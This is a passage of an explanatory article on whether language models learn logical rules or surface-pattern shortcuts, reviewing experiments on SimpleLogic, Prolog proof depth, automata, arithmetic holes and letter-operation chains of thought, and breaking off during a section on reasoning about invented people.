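# Do language models learn logical rules or surface patterns? The evidence and what it implies for training data

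## What it would mean for a model to have learned a rule

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Large language models now solve many problems of deduction, the form of reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might apply a logical rule, which is a form of inference that holds whatever its terms refer to, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". Or it might rely on surface patterns, which are regularities in wording, names, counts or layout that often go with the right answer but do not make it right. The two methods give much the same results on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's conclusions and to the developers who choose its training data.

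### How developers train a language model

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its units are connected) to make that token more probable. This stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

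Given the text "Every whale is a mammal. Moby is a whale. So Moby is a", a network can predict "mammal" by applying a rule to the two premises, or because that word often appears near "whale". Pre-training measures only the prediction error, which is equally small either way.

Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as logic problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers have also trained recent models, known as reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Answering without them is called direct prediction.

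### One problem, solved and guessed

Much of the research uses a simple part of logic built from definite clauses, which are rules of the form "if A1 and A2 and ... then B", with one conclusion and no negation. The following problem has three facts and four such rules. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) generated hundreds of thousands of similar but larger problems.

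Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired. Alice is brave.

1. If kind and tired, then quiet.
2. If quiet, then careful.
3. If careful and brave, then trusted.
4. If rich, then trusted.

Query: is Alice trusted?

Forward chaining answers the query by applying every rule whose conditions all hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new follows. Alice is kind and tired, so the first round adds "quiet". The second round uses "quiet" to add "careful", and the third uses "careful" and "brave" to add "trusted". A fourth round adds nothing, because rule 4 requires "rich", which is neither a given fact nor the conclusion of any rule. The answer is yes, and the proof depth, the number of successive rounds of inference needed to settle the query, is three.

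A program can also work backwards. "Trusted" requires "careful" and "brave", "careful" requires "quiet", and so on until the program reaches the facts. This always gives the same answer as working forwards, so a model that has learned the rule doesn't have to use one particular procedure.

A guesser that only counts can get this problem right. Suppose the answer is yes for most problems with four or more rules in the collection this one came from. This is a natural assumption because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove any. The guesser counts four rules and correctly answers yes. A different guesser counts how often the query word appears. The query word, "trusted", ends two of the four rules, so there are two ways it might be proved, while "quiet" and "careful" end one rule each. This guesser also correctly answers yes, although neither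 has checked whether Alice is kind.

If we change one word in rule 2 so that it reads "If rich, then careful", the chain stops at "quiet". Nothing else leads to "trusted", so the correct answer is no. But the problem still has four rules, and two of them still end in "trusted", so both guessers wrongly answer yes.

The number of rules in this example is a statistical feature, a measurable property of a problem that correlates with its answer. A shortcut is a procedure that uses such features, or resemblance to earlier problems, to reach the answer. The original and altered problems form a counterfactual pair, two nearly identical problems whose correct answers differ because of a small logical change.

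### What each account predicts

Nobody can simply read "forward chaining" off a network's weights, so a working definition has to start from behaviour. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, describes the abstract kind of knowledge as "variables and operations over those variables", much like algebra (Marcus (2024), in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*). A model that has learned "if A then B" in this form applies it the same way whatever A and B stand for and whatever text surrounds them. A model that depends on a pattern will fail wherever the pattern leads to a wrong answer.

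| Change to the problem | If the model applies the rule | If the model uses a surface pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New names or invented words | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls if the old words carried the cue |
| New wording, same logic | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls if the phrasing carried the cue |
| Extra facts with no bearing on the query | The answer stays the same | The answer may shift with the counts |
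| Same kind of problem from a different generator | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls if the correlations differ |
| One word that reverses the correct answer | The answer reverses | The answer often stays as it was |
| More steps than any training problem needed | Accuracy holds up to the model's computational limits | Accuracy falls soon after the familiar range |

A good result on one row rules out only the shortcuts that the change would disrupt. For example, a model that guesses by counting rules would still pass the test with new names, without using any logic. Failure can also have more than one cause. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026), six models lost an average of 28.8% of their performance when the surface form of the problems changed but the logic stayed the same. Some of that loss may have come from misreading convoluted sentences rather than from faulty inference.

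The row on length needs the most care. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an early language model, by hand so that each reasoning layer carried out one round of forward chaining. The network solved every problem up to proof depth 10. It applies the rule by construction, but it would still fail at depth 15 because it doesn't have enough layers. Success on problems longer than any in training is called length generalization. Its absence is evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule only if the model has enough layers to solve the longer problems.

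Large models that write out their steps can do far more computation, but their accuracy still drops on deep problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems in Prolog, a programming language for logic, at depths from 0 to 22. Half the queries had a proof, so guessing would score about 50%. All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most of them approached 50%. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest problem in half a second.

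Deeper problems in this test also had much longer texts, up to about 62,000 tokens, so a control with four of the models kept the text the same and varied only the depth of the query. Accuracy still fell, from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. Text length also lowered accuracy, since the same four models scored 99% at depth 0 when the text was short. The models' stated reasons are more informative than their scores. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 unprovable queries at that depth, but it also wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, so much of its success on the unprovable queries came from a tendency to answer no.

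Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that these models have not learned a robust, general version of backward inference. Much of that conclusion depends on the word "robust". A model that performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time completes a thousand-step proof without error only 37% of the time, and an error in looking up a fact would naturally lead it to answer "unprovable" and misstate what was missing. So the results show that the models' inference is unreliable over long proofs, but not whether the models apply a rule with some errors or have no rule at all. For some purposes the distinction hardly matters. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that we want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call it reasoning.

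*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise way to tell in advance how far one kind of pattern use can reach. Suppose a learner has seen two fragments of input in the same surroundings several times, and the two always led to the same output. The learner can then swap one for the other in a new input. "Coverage" is the set of all inputs that such swaps can connect to a training example. A learner can answer correctly inside coverage by substitution alone, but needs some other mechanism to answer correctly outside it.

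In their experiments, small models learned a task that chained together two randomly filled lookup tables. Inside coverage, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts showing that two fragments were interchangeable. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty. Because the tables were random, no learner could have done better there, so the chance-level score reflects the limit of what the training data could teach, not a failure to find a rule. In deduction, by contrast, the rules determine the right answer to every unseen problem, so a model that keeps answering correctly outside coverage has learned more than which fragments are interchangeable.

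### Why high scores on familiar problems cannot decide

Developers commonly test a model on problems they chose at random and held out of training. These problems are new to the model but come from the same source as the training problems. A high score shows that the model has learned something that works on problems from that source, but not whether it has learned a rule or a surface pattern.

A standard result in learning theory, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, apply to language models, makes the point exact. Suppose that a learner picks the shortest procedure that gets all *n* training problems right, and that this procedure takes *k* bits to describe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new problems from the same source is at most

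(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

For *k* = 1,000, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. It depends on the length of the description, not its content, so a 1,000-bit shortcut that fits the training problems has the same guarantee as a 1,000-bit version of forward chaining. The two may still disagree on problems from a different distribution.

A learner that favours the shortest description will choose a shortcut over the rule whenever the shortcut is shorter. Yang and colleagues describe long written solutions in which the result of an intermediate step happens to equal the final answer throughout training. Copying that result is simpler than working out the answer, and it fits the training data just as well.

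A single shortcut, such as counting the rules in a problem, is wrong too often to produce a score of 99%, but a network can combine many shortcuts. Among the problems that Zhang and colleagues generated with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The figure rose to 97.5% among those in which facts and rules also averaged about 2.7 terms each, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. For problems in that subset, these three features were nearly enough to determine the answer.

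The solution is to test the model under a distribution shift, a difference between how the training problems and the test problems were produced. If the logic stays fixed while the correlations change, the rule and the shortcut give different answers, so the score is evidence of which one the model uses.

### Between rule and pattern

Several possibilities besides a rule or a surface pattern fit the evidence equally well. A model might have many narrow heuristics that each work for a limited range of cases and together cover nearly all of them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes this arrangement in models that do arithmetic. It sorts 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation into recognizable types of heuristic. Each neuron slightly raises the likelihood of certain answers, and together these increases produce the right one. Switching off neurons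 of one type generally hurt performance more on problems that fit the heuristic than on others. A model could handle deduction the same way, with one heuristic for short chains of inference and another for queries that don't match any rule's conclusion. It would then fail on rare combinations that none of its heuristics fit.

A model might also have learned the rule but have a stronger habit that overrides it. Given the premises that all fish live on land and that a trout is a fish, the valid conclusion is that a trout lives on land, but the model's training text describes trout as living in water. Errors caused by such habits should occur mostly where the habit conflicts with the rule, and should largely disappear when the terms are neutral. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system's internal representations would allow, from performance, what it does on a given task. Studdiford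 and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite a human example in which people who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones are slower to judge that 798 is even, and often mistake it for odd.

A model may apply a rule only when it writes out its steps. To answer directly, it has to fit the whole chain of inference into one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each written conclusion becomes part of the text, so the next step can start from it. A model could therefore apply "if A then B" flawlessly one line at a time and still do little better than guess when it has to answer immediately. Researchers can test for this by comparing the two modes on the same problems, then altering the written steps to see whether the answer changes.

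The human case of 798 also shows why errors alone prove little, since few would say that someone who stumbles over it has no idea what an even number is. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people are imperfect at rule-like generalization as a whole, and that the gap between them and neural networks is smaller than ever. An experiment also has to specify which rule it is testing before it can count errors. Reasoning models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) were nearly perfect where everyday inference agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday inference much less well where the two diverge.

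Hardly anyone disputes that the models get results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and even Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the best-known sceptics, told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". He hypothesises that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that most of the time they probably do not learn the underlying algorithm. Sceptics often cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which found that the accuracy of reasoning models on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain complexity. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls those results wrong and attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He thinks OpenAI's model is "reasoning like a human would". Studdiford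 and Lupyan might accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, since they think people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

Marcus holds that any adequate system must manipulate symbols, and that this will probably require combining dedicated machinery with neural networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, agree that such structure matters, but they find that ordinary networks develop it on their own. They could closely approximate the internal states of seven large language models with explicit pairings of elements and positions, such as "cats" with "subject". When they edited those pairings in one model, its behaviour changed as they expected. The two camps disagree mainly about whether training on data is enough to produce abstract structure, and less about whether reasoning needs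 it.

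## Small models tested on the same logic sampled in a different way

Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with *n* layers, given the right weights, can solve every problem in their collection, SimpleLogic, that needs at most *n* − 2 rounds of inference. They illustrated the proof with a BERT whose weights they set by hand. If a trained BERT of the same size fails on these problems, the reason can't be that the network lacks the capacity for deduction. They then trained an ordinary BERT on the problems to find out whether it would learn to solve them the same way.

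### What a fixed number of layers can do

BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates all the lists together, one layer at a time. In each layer, a step called attention compares each list with the others and copies information mainly from those that match it. A second step then transforms each list separately.

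The proof shows how these parts can carry out forward chaining. No rule in SimpleLogic has more than three conditions, so the first layer turns each rule into a list with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a numerical signature that identifies a word and a number that records whether the network has proved that word yet. A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose only condition is a dummy.

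Each layer after that performs one round of inference. Attention matches every condition with the conclusions that carry the same signature, and gives extra weight to conclusions that the network has already proved. The condition's truth value then lies between 0.8 and 1 if some rule or fact has proved the word, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has. The second part of the layer adds up the three truth values of each rule. If the sum is *s*, it computes

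10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)].

When all three conditions hold, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any condition fails, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. So the rule adds its conclusion only if every condition holds, and the next layer can then use it. The first layer processes the text and the last outputs the answer, which leaves ten layers for inference in the standard 12-layer BERT.

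In this construction, each layer applies all the rules at once, so the number of layers needed depends on the depth of the proof and hardly at all on the number of rules. In the problem about Alice, the network must derive "quiet" before it can derive "careful", so it needs three layers of inference however many other rules there are.

A cleverer design might do more than one round per layer, but almost certainly not an unlimited number. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of parallel stages can work out everything that follows from an arbitrary set of definite clauses. If they are right, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve all such problems by direct prediction, as Vompa and Tammet (2026) point out in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. A model that writes out its steps avoids this limit because it runs through all its layers again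 for every token.

### Correct answers in fewer layers than steps

The limit concerns the hardest problems. Many other tasks look sequential but have a fast parallel solution, and Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, found that training often leads to one. An automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. It reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to a fixed table:

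*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Here σₜ is the symbol at step *t*, *q*ₜ is the state after reading it, and δ is the table. One of the simplest automata is a switch that flips when it reads a 1 and doesn't change when it reads a 0. The obvious way to find its position after 100 symbols is to follow all 100 updates, which would take about 100 layers if each layer did one update.

A transformer can work out the switch's final position in one layer. The switch ends up flipped if the sequence has an odd number of 1s, so attention can total the 1s and the second part of the layer can determine whether the total is odd. This method is specific to counting, but a more general one treats each symbol as a function that sends every state to some next state. A network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 100 symbols take seven rounds instead of 100.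 Liu and colleagues proved that for a large class of automata, some fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For the remaining automata, the smallest of which has 60 states, a fixed number of layers is not enough unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different are actually the same.

Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need far fewer layers than steps. A complete solution is always right, unlike a guess based on counting rules, but a network may learn only part of one. The experiments used networks similar to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 1 to 16 layers. For each of the 19 automata, the best training run scored above 99% on new random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most a million sequences in training, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they cannot have memorized the answers.

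A random sequence of 100 zeros and ones nearly always contains between 35 and 65 ones. A network can therefore do very well by learning which totals in that range are odd, but it sees almost no training examples with a total of 80. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones in the switch task, accuracy fell. The networks did poorly on totals that had been rare in training, which is consistent with this explanation. They also failed on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed at 100% in both tests. So did a transformer that had a built-in bias toward recent text and had learned to write down its intermediate states.

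The failed networks are hard to class as using either a rule or a surface pattern. They add up the 1s, which is a valid method for any sequence. Only the last step, from the total to "odd" or "even", depends on what was common in training.

### One kind of problem, two generators

SimpleLogic removes most of the difficulties that could explain a network's failure. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings are ignored, so Alice can be both "happy" and "sad". The wording follows a fixed template. No query needs more than six rounds of inference, and the hand-built network can do ten.

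Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators for their training data that produce plenty of smaller problems as well as large ones. Picking problems at random from the whole collection would have yielded almost no smaller ones, because more than 99.99% of the problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

The rules-first generator ("rule-priority" in the paper) chooses how many adjectives, rules and facts to use, fills them in at random, picks a random query and runs forward chaining to find the answer. The labels-first generator ("label-priority") starts by arranging the adjectives in levels and labels each one true or false. It then gives each adjective above the bottom level a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the level below with the same label. It also adds random rules as distractors, rejecting any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives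 on the bottom level become the facts, and the answer to a query is the label that adjective received at the start.

Both generators can produce any problem in the collection and differ only in how often they produce each kind. Forward chaining solves all the problems. Zhang and colleagues took 560,000 problems from each generator, 80,000 at each depth from 0 to 6, and set some aside for testing. They trained one BERT on each dataset and another on a mixture of both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each proof depth. Its last row uses a modified labels-first generator, which tends to give each query more alternative proofs.

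| Training problems | Test problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
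| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, modified | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The network trained on rules-first data scored 95.5% on rules-first problems at depth 6, but 57.3% on labels-first problems of the same depth, little better than chance. Training on both kinds of data fixed this failure, but the resulting network still scored only 55.2% at depth 6 on the modified problems.

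The most damaging result comes from the network trained on labels-first problems and tested on rules-first problems. A network that had learned a sound but limited version of forward chaining would do best on the shallowest problems and get worse with depth. This one scored 66.9% at depth 1 and 53.0% at depth 2, then rose to 69.2% at depth 6. Proving a query at depth 1 takes a single rule whose conditions are all among the facts. So the network could not reliably perform even one step of "if A then B; A; therefore B" on problems sampled differently from those it trained on, although it was almost perfect on problems sampled the same way.

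The results in the other direction are less clear-cut. The network trained on rules-first problems scored 99.3% on labels-first problems at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of their networks learned to reason, and add that even on familiar shallow problems the scores tend to stop just short of 100%. But one would also expect the scores at depths 2 and 3 from a network that had learned two or three rounds of real inference and guessed from statistical features when a problem needed more.

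### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

Adding a rule never removes a conclusion, a property logicians call monotonicity. If we keep the adjectives and facts in a large set of problems fixed and add random rules to each, the share of provable queries can only rise. Queries that already had a proof keep it, and some of the others gain one.

Zhang and colleagues expect the correlation between the number of rules and the answer to appear in any dataset, unless its designer deliberately breaks it, for instance by giving fewer facts to problems with more rules. In their rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of problems with 80. They found the same upward trend in the labels-first data and in problems drawn uniformly from the collection. The relationship differed each time, so a guess based on the number of rules that is well calibrated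 for one source can be badly off for another.

Many other features correlate with the answer. More facts also make a proof more likely, while longer rules make it less likely because more conditions have to hold. One measure of length is the average number of adjectives per fact or rule, which is 13/7, or about 1.9, in the problem about Alice. Vompa and Tammet, who used the same generators, found that the answer correlates more strongly with the number of times the query word appears (0.43 in their rules-first data) than with the number of rules (0.28).

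They also found a subtler feature in how earlier work balanced its problems by depth. A query with no proof has no ordinary proof depth, so that work measured how far a search could go backwards from the query before it failed. Problems balanced this way still differ in forward chaining from the facts, which runs out after a few rounds in most of the unprovable ones. A network could therefore guess "true" whenever the facts lead to a long series of conclusions, without checking whether the query is among them.

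To find out whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which half the answers were "true" at every number of rules up to 80. This is expensive. Suppose that a share *p* of the problems with a given number of rules are true, and that *p* is more than one half. To balance the group, we keep all the false problems and an equal number of true ones, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, the generator has to produce

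1 / (2(1 − *p*))

times as many. The researchers generated 5.6 million problems to get 560,000 balanced ones. To balance the data up to 110 rules, they would have needed about 56 million.

The original network scored 95.5% at depth 6 on ordinary rules-first problems but only 88.3% on the balanced ones, so part of its accuracy must have come from the number of rules or something correlated with it. A new network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on labels-first problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original. Removing a single feature thus improved accuracy by 10.8 points, but the new network still did much worse on these problems than on the kind it was trained on, where it scored 94.4%.

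The same formula shows why this method soon becomes impractical, since a few features together can nearly determine the answer. Balancing the rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts takes about 5.5 times as many problems. The factor rises to 20 when the average length of facts and rules is also fixed, and to 55.6 when the number of rules is fixed as well. The last figure covers only one combination of values for three already identified features. However, the argument does not rule out methods other than discarding surplus problems. Vompa and Tammet later removed most of the correlation with the number of rules by adding counterfactual pairs.

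### Removing the neighbouring cases

Nobody can list every feature a network might use, so another approach is to remove the training examples that most resemble the test. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, did this with arithmetic, where similar problems are easy to identify. They placed all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 on a grid, with one number along each axis. They held out a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 for testing and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest, which was more than 95% of the grid.

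With the square removed from training, GPT-2 answered correctly near the square's edges but failed towards the middle, where the nearest training example was furthest away. If it had learned to add, the missing square should have made little difference, because all the digits and numbers in it also occurred elsewhere in training. When the researchers instead held out 30% of the grid at random, GPT-2 got every test sum right. The region of failure, which they call a hole, disappeared when they shrank the square from 20 numbers wide to 10, so that every test sum had training examples close by. Larger squares gave lower accuracy.

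The same thing happened with four other tasks, including the formula *a* + 2*b* + 3 and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. Hu and colleagues also repeated some examples to even out the frequencies, in case numbers around 50 had simply become too rare in training, but the hole remained.

Their most surprising test involved modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Other researchers had found that small networks trained on this task seem to use a real algorithm, representing numbers as angles and adding them. Hu and colleagues used the same training set-up but removed a square of neighbouring cases, about 8% of the total, and the networks again did poorly on the removed cases. Networks that seem to use a general method may therefore still need examples from every region before the method works there.

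When GPT-2 learned to write out the addition digit by digit, the holes became triangles whose edges followed the points where a digit has to be carried. The network could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every example with that step was in the square removed from the training data. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that writing out the steps doesn't make the network use rules either, and that it only repeats steps from its training data.

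Their own definition leaves room for a different reading. They accept that anyone who adds by rule has to remember some basic facts, and they count a method as rule-based if those facts are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size could easily cover them. Column addition needs only 200 such facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that combines the facts correctly and fails only where one is missing arguably meets this definition. It has not understood that 4 + 4 + 1 is one more than 4 + 4, but it is doing something much more general than the network that answered directly. (In a separate experiment, fine-tuning models to quote an explicit rule at each step helped them add longer numbers.)

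### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested written steps more directly, with networks that had never seen human language. The networks learned two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that APPL becomes NCCY. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so that NCCY becomes CCYN. Each problem gave a string and two operations, and the network had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

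In one experiment the training data contained three of the four possible sequences: rotate twice, rotate then shift, and shift then rotate. The network was then tested on the fourth, shift twice. It had practised shifting as both a first and a second step, so a learner that understood the two operations separately would have had no difficulty. The network wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but only 0.01% of its final answers were right. Zhao and colleagues explain that it continued as in the most similar sequence from its training data. In their example, a different network, trained only to rotate and then shift, was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, then shifted instead of rotating and answered HFCU.

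The opposite error also occurred. Because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order, a network trained only to rotate and then shift got every answer right when asked to shift and then rotate. But it still rotated first, so it never wrote the correct intermediate string. Scoring only the final answers would have missed this error. When the researchers used shifting and reversing, for which the order does matter, the same kind of test produced no correct answers.

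Some of the other tests are weaker evidence. In one, the training data contained only one operation and the test required the other. Every network failed, but no learner could know what an operation does from a name it has never seen. In another, a network trained only on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of three and five letters, and often forced its output to the old length. Given IGLLQ, it answered TYYV, which has one letter too few. But every training example fitted both "rotate every letter" and "write exactly four letters". When the researchers packed the training text so that the network saw more varied lengths, it did better on new ones.

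Zhao and colleagues also support their view with a theorem. It concerns the expected error on the test problems, where *n* is the number of training examples and *B* is the largest possible error on one problem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

The quantity Δ measures how different the training and test problems are, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. If we count each wrong answer as an error of 1, then *B* is 1. Problems that ask for two shifts never occur in training, so Δ is also 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below about 2, which is true of any network, even a perfect one. The theorem limits how bad the results can be on unfamiliar problems but does not show that they will be bad, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

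In one of those experiments, a network could generally handle the new sequences after a very small amount of further training on them, about 15 examples in every 100,000. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It may also mean that the network already had most of what it needed and learned from a few examples that the operations could occur in any order.

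### Which objections later work has answered

BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so a larger, more modern model might have learned the rule in SimpleLogic. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *There’s No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, using eight language models of roughly three to eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 logic problems from their own generator, then tested it on new problems from that generator and on problems made by the rules-first and labels-first methods. The models had to answer directly, and no problem needed more than three steps. The table shows the percentage of three-step problems that six of the models and o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025, answered correctly. The researchers did not fine-tune o3-mini.

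| Model | Own generator | Rules first | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.4 | 93.2 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| o3-mini, not fine-tuned | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

A larger and newer model can still fail this test. Qwen2.5-7B has dozens of times as many weights as BERT, yet its score dropped 23 points when the problems came from the labels-first generator. Size seems to help, since the two best fine-tuned models have eight billion weights and the worst has three billion.

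Even Llama-3.1-8B, which lost no accuracy in this comparison, was sensitive to details with no logical significance. Ariyani and colleagues noticed that labels-first problems sometimes repeat a premise, and that both of the older generators put all the simple facts at the end. When they added repeated premises to the rules-first and labels-first problems, the model's accuracy fell. When they moved the facts to the beginning, it fell by as much as 14% on rules-first problems. Training on examples with repeated premises reduced the effect of repetition. Training on examples with the facts in varied positions narrowed the gaps between positions but made the model worse at three-step labels-first problems.

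Hu and colleagues also tried larger models, and the results favour the objection somewhat more. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. With a square removed, there was no clear hole. But when they replaced the digits with the letters A to I, the hole came back, although the rule for adding was the same. They suggest that earlier training had given the model habits that suit ordinary digits, and they cannot rule out that it had already seen some of the test sums. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, got 97.5% of the sums in a missing square right, compared with 99.98% after a random split, and its errors clustered in one part of the square. So the effect is much smaller in more capable models but has not disappeared.

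Vompa and Tammet also used rules-first and labels-first problems, but with networks modelled on Llama 3, a much more recent design than BERT. Their results partly answer a related complaint, that BERT's original design was at fault. The older shortcuts remained a problem until Vompa and Tammet changed the data and the training. After those changes, sufficiently deep networks did nearly as well predicting answers directly as they did with written steps, except on proofs deeper than any in training. This suggests that BERT's failures did not come from a limit of transformers as such, since similar networks can do much better with different training.

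Critics can also object that the training data were too narrow. Training on only one kind of problem does little to favor learning the rule over any other pattern that fits the data. The mixed training by Zhang and colleagues only begins to address this, since it combined just two generators. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models with broad earlier training, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter problems. Both models solved every familiar two-step problem, but none of the easier one-step problems and almost none of the three-step ones.

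This result answers the objection less fully than it seems to, because the fine-tuning data contained only two-step problems, and the models learned, among other things, that an answer always takes two steps. The experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can make even a broadly trained model follow a rigid template, but not that the model lacked a more general ability before fine-tuning.

The best evidence that the failure is not permanent is that o3-mini, without any special training, scored between 98% and 100% at every depth on problems from all three generators that Ariyani and colleagues used. Those problems are short, though, and the comparison cannot show why o3-mini was reliable, because it differs from the fine-tuned models in several ways. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, its training included rewards, and its training data is not public.

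## Small models tested on names they have never seen

The SimpleLogic networks were trained and tested on the same 150 adjectives. A network could have scored just as well by learning each inference separately for every adjective, without being able to apply it to a new one. Testing with new names checks for this directly, because a rule such as "if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A" also applies to names the network has never seen.

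A new name can be an unfamiliar combination of familiar pieces or a token that never occurred in training. In the second case, a network can fail for reasons unrelated to logic.

### Known people and strangers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on descriptions of invented people. Each description comes from a small family graph of three people, their jobs and the relations between them. One pair has an inverse relation, such as father and son, and another has a symmetric one, such as friend. (In the data, "father" and "son" are exact inverses, and daughters are left out.) The descriptions of the training graphs give both directions, stating that A is the father of B and that B is the son of A. The networks also read descriptions of another 500 graphs, but these give only one direction.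 The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to answer questions, using only the graphs described in both directions.

The researchers asked three kinds of question. Recall questions test facts given in the 500 one-sided descriptions. Missing-direction questions test facts the descriptions leave out. For example, if the text gives only "A is the father of B", the question is who the son of A is. Stranger questions are about two people who are not in the training text. Before fine-tuning, the researchers posed the stranger questions as sentences to complete ("A is the father of B. B is the son of ..."), and afterwards as ordinary questions.

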